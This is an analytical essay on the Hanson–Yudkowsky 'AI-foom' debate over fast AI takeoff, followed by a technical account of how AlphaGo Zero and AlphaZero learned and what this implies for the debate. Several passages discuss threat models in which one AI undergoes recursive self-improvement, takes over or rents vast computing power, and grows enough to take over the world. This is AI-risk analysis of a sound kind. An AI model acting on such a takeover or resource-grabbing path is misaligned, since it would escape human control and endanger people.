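# AlphaGo Zero and the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate over fast AI takeoff

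## The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, or AI-foom debate, is a dispute about how artificial intelligence (AI) will come to exceed human ability. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the question in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky argued that a single system could go from modest to overwhelming capability within weeks or even hours, while Hanson expected the gains to arrive in many places and spread through the economy. The dispute revived in October 2017, when DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, and Yudkowsky took the result as evidence for his side. Judging that claim requires knowing what each man had argued beforehand.

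Hanson taught economics at George Mason University and had earlier spent nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky worked on AI that improves itself and on how to give such a system safe goals, a project he called Friendly AI. They exchanged their first two posts in June 2008 and most of the others in November and December, with guest posts by James Miller and Carl Shulman. In June 2011 they debated the same themes in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's employer, published the posts, a transcript of the live debate and some later material as a book, also titled *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

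### What they disagreed about

Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented. In his post *Setting the Stage*, Hanson wrote that they disagreed most about the chance that one hand-coded system would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put that chance below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

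The debate's slang for such an event is "foom". Yudkowsky used it to mean a rise over weeks or hours, after which one AI could quickly produce technology that would take humans decades. He later said his argument would still hold if a foom lasted two years. Takeoff speed is a broader term for how quickly and smoothly AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it.

Hanson expected fast change. He read history as a series of growth modes, each much faster than the one before: animal brains from some 600 million years ago, humans from 2 million years ago, farming from 10,000 years ago and industry from 200 years ago. He thought another jump was likely within about a century, and guessed that the world economy would then double every week to month. He expected this jump to come from software copies of human brains, before anyone managed to write an AI by hand. But he doubted locality, the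 degree to which a gain in capability stays with one project instead of spreading. Yudkowsky wrote that most critics objected to the "fast" part of his scenario, while Hanson objected to the "local" part.

### Yudkowsky's case

Yudkowsky's argument starts from the position that intelligence is mostly architecture, and that architecture is mostly a matter of deep insights. He stated this position, without arguing for it, in his post *What I Think, If Not Why* near the end of the debate. Architecture here means the general design of a mind or learning system, as distinct from content, which is the accumulated knowledge, skills and special-purpose parts that a system uses, whatever its design. An insight, for Yudkowsky, is a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did in physics.

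Yudkowsky used chess to show how much effort it could save to know a problem's regularities. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov, searched the tree of possible moves. Such a search usually needs exponentially more computing for each equal gain in strength. Kasparov used the game's regularities, and human players seem to gain rank roughly in proportion to the hours they study. If intelligence has similar regularities, whoever finds them can avoid a great deal of brute-force work.

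Yudkowsky's main evidence that design matters so much was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. By the figures he used, the two species share about 95 percent of their DNA, their lineages parted only a few million years ago, and the human brain has about four times the volume. Yet four chimpanzees working together cannot match one human. Natural selection produced humans from the common ancestor without foresight and under roughly constant pressure, and the later steps did not take ten times as long as the earlier ones. Yudkowsky concluded that the search for better brain designs does not meet diminishing returns up to the human level, and that the slope of improvement there must be steep. He also saw nothing special about the human level that would flatten the slope just beyond it.

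In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky says the chimpanzee comparison only lightly suggests a critical threshold. He concedes that a few million years is long enough for many complex adaptations, so the gap between chimpanzees and humans may have come from a series of changes, each making the next possible. The decisive change may also have been in motivation, with more curious individuals using the same brainpower differently. And none of this necessarily applies to systems that programmers build. Given these concessions, the comparison makes a period of rapid improvement plausible but gives little idea of where an AI project would reach one.

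The last component is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves the design or methods that produce its further improvement. Yudkowsky compared it to reinvesting the interest on a bond. If the owner spends the interest each year, the total received grows linearly, y = m·t, but if the owner reinvests it, growth depends on what has already accumulated, dy/dt = m·y, so the total grows exponentially, y = e^(m·t). In his account of human history, brains stayed roughly constant while the knowledge they produced compounded. An AI able to rewrite its own thinking would use what it learned to improve the thinking itself, so the old growth curve should not simply continue.

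Yudkowsky did not believe that anyone could solve such equations for a real AI. He expected the loop of self-improvement either to die out or to run away, and he compared it to a nuclear pile. Let k be the number of further improvements that each improvement sets off. An optimising compiler, which makes programs run faster, might speed itself up by 20 percent, then use that speed to find more savings and reach 24 percent, then 24.8, with a ceiling at 25. Here k is one fifth, so each gain is smaller than the last and the process dies out. In the first critical pile, at Chicago in 1942, the corresponding number for neutrons was 1.0006. Because this was above one, the reaction grew, doubling every two minutes. A smooth rise at a pace humans could follow would require diminishing returns to follow just the right curve, which Yudkowsky thought very unlikely.

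One commenter under *Hard Takeoff* called this a false dichotomy, since m in the bond equation can take any value and nothing in the equation divides slow from fast. The commenter was right about the equation, but the threshold comes from the comparison with the nuclear pile, and nobody had measured whether improvements in AI behave like neutrons.

### Hanson's case

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the gains to itself, and plans to expand suddenly once it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but he lost most of his funding in the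 early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded in his post *Friendly Teams* that an effective tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky answered that a computer mouse does not design better mice, so Engelbart's k, the average number of further improvements each improvement leads to, was far below 1. The outcome might have been different if each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. This is a reasonable answer about feedback, but it does not address Hanson's point about how many small insights a working system needs.

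Hanson took that point from the study of economic growth, where innovations are numerous and mostly modest, and other people copy, buy or imitate them. He listed the conditions under which the best competitor pulls far ahead of the rest. One was "lumpy design", meaning that competitors differ more when quality depends more on a few crucial choices. Lumpiness here is the degree to which progress comes in a few large innovations instead of many small ones. Leaks of information and shared standards narrow the gap by letting laggards catch up. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added several factors of his own, focusing mostly on the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input.

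Hanson's example of the value of content was Cyc, a project to write common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Its founder, Douglas Lenat, had earlier built EURISKO, a program that revised its own rules of thumb. EURISKO won a championship in the war game Traveller and then ran out of improvements to make. Yudkowsky thought EURISKO had lacked insight. Lenat concluded instead that architecture is overrated and that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little, a view that Hanson's post *I Heart Cyc* endorses as reasonable. Yudkowsky replied that Cyc held almost no real knowledge, only tokens with English names. He pointed out that one cannot explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France, even though a chimpanzee's mind is far more sophisticated than Cyc. Hanson answered that computers already do many things nobody can train a chimpanzee to do.

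Hanson answered the chimpanzee argument in separate remarks. Commenting on Yudkowsky's post *Surprised by Brains*, he granted that early humans had stumbled on key innovations in the brain. These could not pass to chimpanzees, because species boundaries block the transfer of useful genes, so they spread only as humans did. Among humans, though, innovations have also spread by imitation and communication, which has limited the advantage of whoever had them first. In a later post, *Two Visions of Heritage*, he described what we inherit from the past, from cells and minds to the habits of farming and industry, as mostly content that has steadily accumulated within existing architectures. Together, these remarks suggest a cultural explanation of the gap, in which a change in the brain let humans pass on what they learned and most of the visible difference in power has accumulated since.

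Yudkowsky also held that human brains became important when language and writing let skills accumulate across generations, so the comparison with chimpanzees cannot settle much between him and Hanson. A modest change in brain design would produce the same gap between the species whether it made culture possible or made each individual far cleverer. Only the second kind of change suggests that an AI could get far ahead quickly without drawing on a society's accumulated content.

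Hanson found the mathematics of self-improvement unpersuasive. He argued that in real economies dozens of factors speed each other up, yet the total usually grows at a steady exponential rate, with rare jumps to a faster one. A model that includes only two of these factors and ignores diminishing returns will predict growth that runs to infinity. He also tried to estimate what a foom would need. Twenty insights, each doubling a system's power and giving just enough help to find the next, would multiply its power by about a million (2^20). He thought this was far too little, since a system would have to grow by something like twenty orders of magnitude to take over the world. Yudkowsky disputed that figure. He imagined humans working for some years to bring the AI to a critical point, after which it would grow by two to six orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology, and by more only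 after that.

They also disagreed about whether the human mind's visible defects mean that quick gains are possible. Yudkowsky estimated that scientists waste so much thought on false trails and stubborn attachments that correcting this alone would speed up the thinking part of science a thousandfold. Hanson replied that someone can see that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to build a car. Hanson's point seems stronger to me, because improvements can be possible and still be hard to find.

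### What it means for evidence to favour a view

An update is a change in how probable someone holds a view to be, made in response to evidence. The size of the change depends on the likelihood ratio: how probable the observation was if the view is true, divided by how probable it was if the view is false. Yudkowsky's post *The Mechanics of Disagreement* illustrates this with a fair coin. If a reasoner you trust reports an 80 percent probability that the coin came up heads, that reasoner must have seen evidence four times as likely under heads as under tails. The general rule is

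odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

Suppose an event is four times as likely if Yudkowsky is right about foom as if he is wrong. For someone who starts at 1 percent, Hanson's upper limit, the event raises the odds from 1:99 to 4:99, or about 4 percent. For someone who starts at 10 percent, it raises the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, or about 31 percent. Both have updated correctly on the same evidence, but they still disagree. The first person would reach even odds only if the event were 99 times as likely if Yudkowsky is right. An event can therefore favour Yudkowsky's view while leaving it improbable, and an event that is equally likely under both views should not change anyone's estimate.

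In June 2008, Hanson tried to derive sharp predictions from Yudkowsky's theory of history. He reasoned that if changes to the process that does the improving matter most, the arrival of humans should have raised growth rates much more than farming or industry did, yet the three jumps look about equal. Yudkowsky replied that he had never meant to derive growth rates from the theory, and that it supported only loose, qualitative conclusions. That protects the theory from Hanson's test, but because the theory is compatible with many different outcomes, it gains little support when one of them happens.

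### What each view led one to expect

The 2008 posts do contain testable claims about architecture and content. Yudkowsky held that a well-designed mind would do more than a human with less data, and that a small group of programmer-teachers, and later a large pool of electronic data, would be enough to supply it. If so, improving the general design should bring large gains, and adding knowledge to a poor design should help little. On Hanson's view, systems should improve mostly by acquiring more and better content, and clever designs that lack content should disappoint. He gave a specific test, which was that serious AI projects should import Cyc's knowledge and translate it into their own format if knowing a lot matters nearly as much as Lenat thought.

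This test is hard to apply to a system with a simple design that builds up a lot of skill by itself. The skill is content by the debate's definition, but the design produced it. In one post, Hanson portrayed Yudkowsky's AI as reinventing everything from its architecture and raw data, with little need for anything humans had accumulated. Yudkowsky said the post misrepresented his views, so it would be unfair to attribute all of it to him.

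Lumpy progress should be visible in the research record. Yudkowsky expected people with real insight into intelligence to gain abrupt advantages over those without it, so one would look for a few ideas that produced discontinuities, or jumps in performance well above the earlier trend. Hanson said that when he looked at AI research he saw endless permutations of a few recycled architectural concepts, and in his closing posts he asked what evidence there was for a dense sequence of powerful insights. He thought insights probably follow something like a power law, with many of narrow scope and a few of very wide scope, so his view allows for an occasional large one. One impressive jump therefore only weakly distinguishes their views, while several in quick succession would be much stronger evidence.

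Hanson called locality "the real sticking point". In his post *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, Yudkowsky argued for it from how AI programmers worked in 2008. They could get databases of raw examples, such as stored chess games, but nobody bought ready-made learned content and plugged it into a new system. Designs differed too much, and it was easier to let each program learn afresh. He thought improvements to one AI's code would be just as hard to move to another, so they would stay where they were made. Hanson pictured a large community of developers with paying customers, common standards and shared content, in which the whole sector might grow very fast while no single project got far ahead. If Yudkowsky was right, there should be little trade in learned content and the leader's advantage should widen, whereas if Hanson was right, rivals should close the gap quickly, and parts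 and skills should move between systems.

A program that beats everyone at a single game provides little evidence for choosing between these views. As Yudkowsky understood it, Hanson's scenario had many AIs, each excelling in a particular field. Yudkowsky doubted that an AI could match human common sense in one field without having a whole mind, but he made an exception for machines like Deep Blue, which win in a specialised, inhuman way.

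Hanson's post *AI Go Foom* summarised the opposing case for a foom as centred on self-rewriting, in which a machine can change its own code and hardware and so improves faster as it gets smarter. Yudkowsky thought this too narrow. *Hard Takeoff* describes recursive self-improvement as the biggest factor and the sharpest break with the past, but it lists others. The human advantage over chimpanzees arose without recursive self-improvement. An AI might also take over or rent thousands of times more computing power, or a final adjustment to its design might carry it past a threshold. Yudkowsky saw these as partly separate routes to a foom, any one of which could be enough. A sharp rise in ability without self-improvement would therefore support one of his routes, but would provide very little evidence about whether recursive self-improvement becomes a runaway process.

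Yudkowsky also described what would count against his view. If researchers smoothly raised an AI to average human ability even though it could not usefully modify itself, that would count against his view to some degree, because he thought it unlikely, though nothing in his analysis ruled it out. According to his analysis, the same kind of system should not then keep improving smoothly to somewhat beyond the level of a very smart human without gaining insight into its own workings or setting off an intelligence explosion.

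## How AlphaGo Zero learned Go and how strong it became

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid and compete to surround territory. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so a computer cannot examine every continuation. DeepMind's AlphaGo programs therefore combined tree search, which looks ahead through possible sequences of moves, with neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Training adjusts these gradually until the outputs are close to the desired ones. AlphaGo Zero differed from its predecessors mainly in where its training data came from.

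### The earlier versions

The first AlphaGo learned largely from people. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a policy network, which gives each possible move a probability, to predict the moves in 160,000 games that strong amateurs had played on KGS, an online Go server. It picked the human move in 57 percent of the positions held back for testing. They then had the network play against earlier copies of itself and adjusted it towards the moves that won. Finally, they took one position from each of 30 million further self-play games and trained a separate value network to predict the winner.

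In a match, both networks guided a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations by simulating many lines of play. When a line reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout, in which a crude but very fast move-picker played the game out to the end. The move-picker matched human choices only 24 percent of the time, but it took 2 microseconds per move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network.

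Silver and colleagues used Elo ratings, a scale of playing strength, to measure how much each part contributed. A player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to win about 75 percent of their games. On a single machine, AlphaGo rated 2,890 when it judged positions with both rollouts and the value network, 2,416 with rollouts alone, and 2,177 with the value network alone. The policy network without search rated 1,517.

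The programmers had also added some knowledge of Go by hand. The networks received 48 layers of information about each position, including how many empty points adjoined each group of stones and whether a move would work in a ladder, a chase that can run across the whole board. A policy network further trained by self-play won more than 80 percent of its games against the version trained only on human games, but the search worked better with the human-trained version. Silver and colleagues presumed this was because people pick a varied set of promising moves, whereas self-play training concentrates on the single best one.

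AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017. Master had the same network design, search and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but unlike Zero, it began its training with human games and still used handcrafted features and rollouts.

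### The training loop

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, published in *Nature* in October 2017. The program replaces the separate policy and value networks with one network that has two outputs. The network's input is the current board position, the seven before it, and whose turn it is. One output, p, is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The other, v, is a number between −1 and 1 that predicts the result for the player about to move, where 1 means a certain win.

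Training starts with random parameters, so p and v are useless at first. The program then plays against itself. For each move, it runs 1,600 simulations of tree search, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows a line of moves down the tree until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network evaluates this position once, and the program uses v to update a running average for each move in the line. The program then chooses its move according to how often the search visited each option. These shares of visits, written π, usually point to much stronger moves than p does, because the search has looked ahead.

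When a game ends, the program stores each position with its π and the game's final result, z. Training adjusts the network so that p moves towards π and v moves towards z. The improved network makes the next searches better, which gives better values of π to learn from. This loop can start from random play because the rules determine the correct result of every game, however bad the moves were.

DeepMind ran self-play in rounds of 25,000 games and trained the network on positions from the most recent 500,000 games. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55 percent of them. To keep the self-play games varied, the program chose each of its first 30 moves at random, in proportion to how often its search had visited each option, and it mixed random noise into the move probabilities at the start of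 each search.

### Choosing a move to explore

The search has to divide its simulations between moves that have done well and moves it has hardly tried. For each legal move a in a position, the program keeps three numbers. N(a) is how many simulations have gone through the move, Q(a) is the average of the v values those simulations found, and P(a) is the probability the network gave the move in advance. The next simulation takes the move with the highest value of Q(a) + U(a), where

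U(a) = c_puct × P(a) × √n / (1 + N(a)).

Here n is the total number of visits to all moves from that position, and c_puct is a constant that sets how much the search explores. U is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely visited. It shrinks as a move gets more visits, so in the long run Q determines which move the search picks.

Suppose there are three candidate moves, the search has made 100 visits, and c_puct is 1. The numbers are invented for illustration.

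| Move | P | N | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 79 | 0.30 | 0.5 × 10 / 80 = 0.063 | 0.363 |
| B | 0.4 | 19 | 0.20 | 0.4 × 10 / 20 = 0.200 | 0.400 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | −0.10 | 0.1 × 10 / 3 = 0.333 | 0.233 |

Move A has the highest average and C has the largest bonus, but B has the highest sum, so the simulation follows B. Suppose the simulation ends in a position that the network values at −0.6 for the player choosing the move. B now has 20 visits, and its average falls to (19 × 0.20 − 0.6) / 20 = 0.16. With the new visit counts, B's sum is 0.351 and A's is the highest at 0.363, so the next simulation follows A.

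When the search is over, the program turns the visits into probabilities:

π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / (the sum of N(b)^(1/τ) over all legal moves b).

The temperature τ controls how random the choice of move is. At τ = 1, each move's probability is its share of the visits, and as τ approaches zero, the probability of playing the most visited move approaches 1. If the search in the example stopped after these 101 visits, π at τ = 1 would be 0.78 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.02 for C. The network had given these moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so training would raise its probability for A in positions like this one.

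### What the network minimises

Training reduces a single number, the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the search's choices and the actual result:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖².

The result z is 1 if the player to move in that position eventually won and −1 if that player lost, so (z − v)² penalises a wrong prediction of the winner. The sum Σ runs over all moves a, and the term is smallest when the network's probabilities p(a) equal the search's π(a). θ stands for all the network's parameters, and ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares. The last term multiplies this sum by a small constant c, which DeepMind set at 0.0001, to discourage large parameters so that the network does not merely memorise its training games.

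In the example, the middle term is 0.77 with the network's original probabilities and would fall to 0.59 if they matched the search's exactly. If the network had predicted v = 0.2 and the player won, the first term would add (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. Gradient descent, a standard procedure, calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the total, averaged over a batch of 2,048 positions, and makes that change.

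Before AlphaGo Zero, programs that learned purely from self-play were often unstable and could lose skills they had learned. David Silver said in an online Q&A in October 2017 that DeepMind's own first attempts had this problem. He thought the new method was stable because the search improves the moves a great deal before the network learns from them. Thomas Anthony, who had been working on almost the same algorithm under the name Expert Iteration, offered some evidence for this in the same discussion. His team's version stayed stable with all the training games replaced every round, without the random noise, and without using the board's symmetries. That leaves the search as the most likely cause. Silver also said that DeepMind had submitted its paper before Anthony's appeared, so two groups had reached the central idea at about the same time. This is weak evidence against strong locality,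 at least for ideas.

### Match results and ratings

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice. The shorter run lasted about three days and used a network of 20 residual blocks, a type of layer group explained below. During that run, the program played 4.9 million games against itself. Its strength rose smoothly, and after 36 hours it surpassed AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours, it won 100 games to 0 against the exact version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, with the same two hours of thinking time per player as in that match.

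The program's style changed considerably over the three days. After 3 hours it greedily tried to capture stones, as human beginners do. By 19 hours its games showed the basics of keeping groups alive and of influence and territory. It learned corner sequences that are standard among professionals, then moved on to variations nobody had known. It was surprisingly late to learn ladders, which human beginners learn early.

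The longer run also started from random parameters. It used a 40-block network and lasted about forty days and 29 million games. This version beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11, again with two hours per player. Silver and colleagues also held a tournament at five seconds per move to compute Elo ratings.

| Program | Human games in training | Hardware for play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
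| AlphaGo Lee | yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, forty days | no | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| The same network without search | no | not stated | 3,055 |

GPUs are graphics processors, which also suit neural networks, and TPUs are chips that Google designed for neural networks.

By the usual formula, a player with a lead of d points wins a share of games equal to 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). AlphaGo Zero's lead of 327 points over Master gives about 87 percent, close to the 89 games it won in the match.

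Without search, AlphaGo Zero plays the move to which its network gives the highest probability. This version rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which searched on 176 GPUs and had beaten a professional. The 2016 policy network rated 1,517 on its own. The rating scales used for the two networks give AlphaGo Fan almost the same rating, so they can be roughly compared, and the newer network was about 1,500 points stronger. Search during play added another 2,130 points. The finished player therefore still depended heavily on search, even though search had already shaped everything the network learned.

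These ratings are less informative about how AlphaGo Zero would do against people. Silver and colleagues reported no games between it and human players. Its victories over programs that had beaten the best professionals are good evidence that it is superhuman, but they do not establish how much stronger than people it is. Ratings from self-play alone are unrealistically high for AlphaGo, so Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to anchor the scale. Silver added in the online discussion that a program trained by self-play is especially good at beating weaker versions of itself. Asked why the training had stopped at forty days, he cited people, resources and priorities, so 5,185 is not necessarily the method's ceiling.

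### Hardware for play and for training

AlphaGo Zero needed much more hardware to learn Go than to play it. In matches it ran on a single machine with four TPUs. Yudkowsky's statement that the program "uses 4 TPUs", in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is therefore right for play. Scientific American wrongly gave the same four TPUs as the training hardware. According to Silver and colleagues, adjusting the network's parameters alone took 64 GPUs and 19 CPU servers, and generating the games took most of the computation. At 0.4 seconds per move, and assuming 200 moves per game, a machine playing one game at a time would need about twelve years to play the 4.9 million games of the three-day run. DeepMind did not state how many machines it used to generate them, and course notes from the University of Alberta list the number as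 still unknown.

Master and AlphaGo Zero share a design that played on 4 TPUs, down from 48 before it. Schrittwieser, answering questions with Silver, attributed the drop mainly to the combined network, which had a better architecture and better training.

### Human games and network design

Two of DeepMind's experiments bear directly on the dispute over architecture versus content. In one, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict moves in the KGS games instead of having it learn from self-play. This network started out stronger and remained better at predicting human moves. After three days it picked the human move in 54.3 percent of positions from professional games, against 49.0 percent for the self-play network. The self-play network was better at predicting who would win those games, with an average squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. It also played much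 better, and overtook the human-trained player within 24 hours.

With this design and several million games of self-play, a program's own games were better training material than a large collection of human ones. But the human games came from amateurs, and a network trained to predict amateurs' moves is unlikely to surpass them without search. The experiment also did not test whether human games help as a starting point for self-play. AlphaGo Master started from human games and lost to AlphaGo Zero 89–11, but it also used handcrafted features and rollouts, and DeepMind did not publish a test that separates the effects of these differences. The handcrafted parts may have held Master back more than the human games did.

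The other experiment kept the training data the same and changed the network. AlphaGo Lee had separate policy and value networks made of 12 convolutional layers, which apply the same small pattern detectors at every point on the board. AlphaGo Zero combined the two into one network of residual blocks, which add their input to their output and so make very deep networks easier to train. The researchers built all four combinations (separate or combined, convolutional or residual), trained each on the same 2 million self-play games from an earlier run of AlphaGo Zero, and then had each play using AlphaGo Zero's search.

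Switching to residual blocks improved the rating by more than 600 points, and combining the networks improved it by about another 600. Under the Elo formula, a 600-point lead means winning about 97 percent of games. Silver and colleagues attributed the benefit of combining the networks partly to faster computation, but mainly to training one network to both choose moves and predict winners, which leads it to develop a representation useful for both tasks.

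This is strong evidence that design mattered, because every network learned from the same games. But the residual network had 39 layers in its main body and the older one had 12, so part of the first 600 points may come from size. The games also came from a program that was already very strong, so the experiment measured how well each design learned from good data, not how far the older design would have got by producing its own. Residual networks came from research on image recognition, so DeepMind was applying someone else's general invention to Go.

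### What the programmers still built in

AlphaGo Zero started without human games, but not without any knowledge of Go. Silver and colleagues listed what they had supplied:

- The complete rules, which the search used to work out the position after each move, to know which moves were legal, and to recognise the end of a game and score it. Games that ran to 722 moves ended there.
- A scoring method for training, Tromp-Taylor scoring, that gives a definite result even if the players stop before settling the borders of their territory. Matches used Chinese rules.
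- The shape of the board. The network took its input as a 19 by 19 image.
- The board's symmetries. Rotating or reflecting a position does not change its value, so each position yielded eight for training, and the search evaluated positions in a randomly chosen orientation. The program also always described the board from the point of view of the player to move.

DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero no other Go knowledge. It lacked even the rule of thumb against filling in one's own "eyes" (the enclosed empty points that keep a group alive), which was standard in all earlier programs.

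The list covers knowledge of Go but leaves out the general machinery. The tree search was built in from the start, and training did not change it. The researchers tuned its settings with an automatic optimiser, using a network from a preliminary run, and tuned them again before the forty-day run. So although training began from random parameters, people had already adjusted the system to learn Go well. Go also suits this machinery unusually well, because a program that knows the rules can simulate the consequences of any move perfectly, any number of times, and every game has a clear winner.

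### AlphaZero

Within two months, DeepMind extended the method beyond Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, which learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. AlphaZero dropped several things that AlphaGo Zero had relied on. It did not use board symmetries, because pawns move in only one direction. It predicted an expected result instead of a win or a loss, because chess games can be drawn. It kept updating a single network, without requiring a new one to win 55 percent of its test games. It used the same search settings in all three games, adjusting only the exploration noise to suit the usual number of legal moves. The programmers still supplied each game's rules and an encoding of its board and moves.

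Chess was a harder test of generality than Go because convolutional networks fit Go better. Go's rules are the same everywhere on the board and depend on neighbouring points, while in chess a queen can cross the board in one move. People had also spent decades handcrafting the strongest chess programs' rules for judging positions and tuning their search.

AlphaZero surpassed the champion chess program Stockfish after 4 hours of training and the champion shogi program Elmo in under 2 hours. In 100-game matches at one minute per move, the fully trained versions beat Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses, and a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky contrasted Deep Blue's huge search with Kasparov's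 use of the game's regularities. AlphaZero falls somewhere between the two.

The conditions of the chess match left it unclear whether Stockfish had the same resources as AlphaZero, a question raised in the Alberta course notes. DeepMind repeated the matches for *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2018. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in its championship. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong library of openings, and it still won when it had only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. It won 91.2 percent of games against Elmo and 61 percent against AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero and Stockfish run on different kinds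 of chip, so an exactly equal contest is impossible, but these results resolve most of the doubt.

The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game-player can be both general and strong. The algorithm was general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, starting from random parameters, so nothing AlphaZero learned about Go helped it with chess.

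The short training times also depended on a lot of hardware. DeepMind used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to generate the games and, in the 2017 runs, 64 second-generation TPUs to train the networks. Training took 9 hours for chess, and generating the chess games on a single chip would have taken about five years. Training for Go took 34 hours in 2017 and 13 days for the 2018 paper, when DeepMind used 16 chips instead of 64 to train the networks.

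## The essays of October 2017 and who changed their mind

In 2016, around the time of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that recent progress in Go had confirmed his predictions from his 2008 debate with Hanson. Hanson replied on Facebook, then summarized his reply in *How Different AGI Software* on Overcoming Bias. He took AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean software with near-human competence at almost every mental task that matters to an economy.

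Hanson argued in 2016 that a single innovation matters less in a system with broader abilities. A firm can gain a lot from one secret improvement to one product, while a nation grows much more steadily because it combines the work of many firms. He compared a Go program to a product and an AGI to a nation, so a small team's large gain at Go did not look unusual to him. He said a formal dataset of software projects would persuade him if some kind of AI software in it showed clearly more generality and lumpiness than the rest. He gave a local foom a nonzero chance but thought the idea got more attention than it deserved.

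A commenter offered a little such data from Arimaa, a board game designed to be hard for computers. The winning program had gained about 400 Elo points over a year. A couple of changes added 80 points each, a few added 25 to 35, and many added less. That fits Hanson's view of innovation. AlphaGo Zero's two changes to its network design, worth about 600 points each, fit it much less well, though two game programs are a very small dataset.

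### What Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo revealed about timing

Takeoff speed is a separate question from how soon AI reaches human level. AGI could arrive in a century and foom within a week, or arrive soon and improve gradually for decades. Yudkowsky had just published a long essay on timing, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced the new post in its *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) on 16 October, two days before DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero.

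In "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence," Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it lets everyone leave the building without looking foolish. He cited a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10 percent. He expected no event short of a working AGI to serve as an alarm, because people could always argue about what an impressive result meant.

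He then asked whether the 2016 AlphaGo had been smoke under the door. Researchers had mostly learned from Deep Blue that a computer could win at chess without general techniques. AlphaGo seemed to him to have come from applying fairly general methods to Go, and he "updated significantly" towards thinking that the human cortex's learning ability is less impressive, and easier to match with enough computing, than he had supposed.

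That was an update about how far existing methods reach, and Yudkowsky declined to predict a date from it. He wrote that after the next breakthrough, nobody would know how many more were needed. One reader compared this to rolling a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up. Before every roll, including the last, the player should expect to need twenty more. The comparison goes a little too far, because AI research builds on earlier work, unlike rolls of a die. Yudkowsky allowed that growing funding and enthusiasm might justify saying the wait was getting shorter, though not by how much.

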